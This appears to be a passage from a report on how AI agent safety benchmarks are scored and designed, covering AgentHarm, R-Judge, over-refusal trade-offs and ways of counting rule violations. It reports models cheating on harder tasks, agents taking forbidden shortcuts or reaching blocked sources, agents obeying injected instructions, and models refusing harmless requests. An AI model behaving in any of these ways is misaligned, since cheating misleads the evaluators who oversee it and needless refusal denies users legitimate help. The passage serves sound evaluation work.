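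The three benchmarks with enough results ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but scored only 0.32 for resisting injected instructions. It also correctly identified only 4% of the harmless runs in R-Judge, the lowest share of the 18 models. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so all three could be right, but a developer who chose a model by one score could end up with one that does poorly on the others.

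The AgentHarm score can also make a weak agent look safe. The score is 1 minus the average share of the harmful task's requirements that the agent fulfils, and it doesn't count refusals separately. An agent that attempts the harmful task and fails through incompetence therefore scores as well as one that refuses. A suite can avoid this by pairing each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same steps. If the agent completes the harmless task and refuses the harmful one, refusal explains its good score much better than a lack of ability does.

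R-Judge has a different flaw. Its main score is F1 for the label "unsafe". If a share π of the runs is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π = 0.527, that gives 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe runs to some degree. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe runs, gives the constant answer only 0.5. Any category that rewards caution also needs harmless cases, because otherwise an agent could score well by always being cautious.

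Small samples can also suggest trade-offs that don't exist. The rank correlation between recognising harmless runs and avoiding harmful tasks was −0.64 across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 models gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative.

A larger study of chatbots found a real trade-off of a different kind. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models, whereas a single factor explained 47% and fitted badly. The authors named the three abilities as follows:

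- **Refusal strictness:** how readily the model declines requests.
- **Truthfulness:** whether its answers avoid common falsehoods. This was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm:** how it handles requests whose danger depends on the situation. This was moderately related to refusal strictness.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 for two pairs of benchmarks. Averaging the rates of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would hide this trade-off. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones averages 67.5%, the same as one that refuses 70% and answers 65%, although the two would suit very different uses.

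The benchmarks' labels didn't always match the factors either. The study describes five of the eight benchmarks as tests of refusing harm, but one grouped with truthfulness and another with contextual harm. All eight test chat answers, not actions with tools, so the three factors may not apply to agents. Still, the factors and the audit together are a strong argument against a single category called `safety`.

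A better design is to check for violations on every task and add special tasks for risks that ordinary work seldom presents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports checking every task, because some models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A separate category of easy safety tests would have missed that. Special tasks are needed for risks such as prompt injection, because evaluators can only see whether an agent obeys injected instructions if the task contains some.

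In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to record the main type of failure and any boundary violations for every run, alongside the score. If a run tries to reach a blocked source, they flag it and don't count its result. Teams that adopt this rule should count flagged runs as failures instead of leaving them out of the total. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, cheats on four and passes five of the other six. Its score is 83% if the cheated runs are left out, but 50% if they count as failures.

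The violation rate should also be calculated only over tasks that give the agent a chance to break the rules. If 20 of 500 tasks offer a forbidden shortcut and the agent takes it in five, it has violated the rules in 1% of all tasks but in 25% of those where it had the chance. The second figure is a better guide to how it will behave when it has that chance. Even an agent with no violations in those 20 tasks could have a true rate as high as 16%, the upper limit of the Wilson interval. It would need about 380 such tasks without a violation to lower that limit to 1%.
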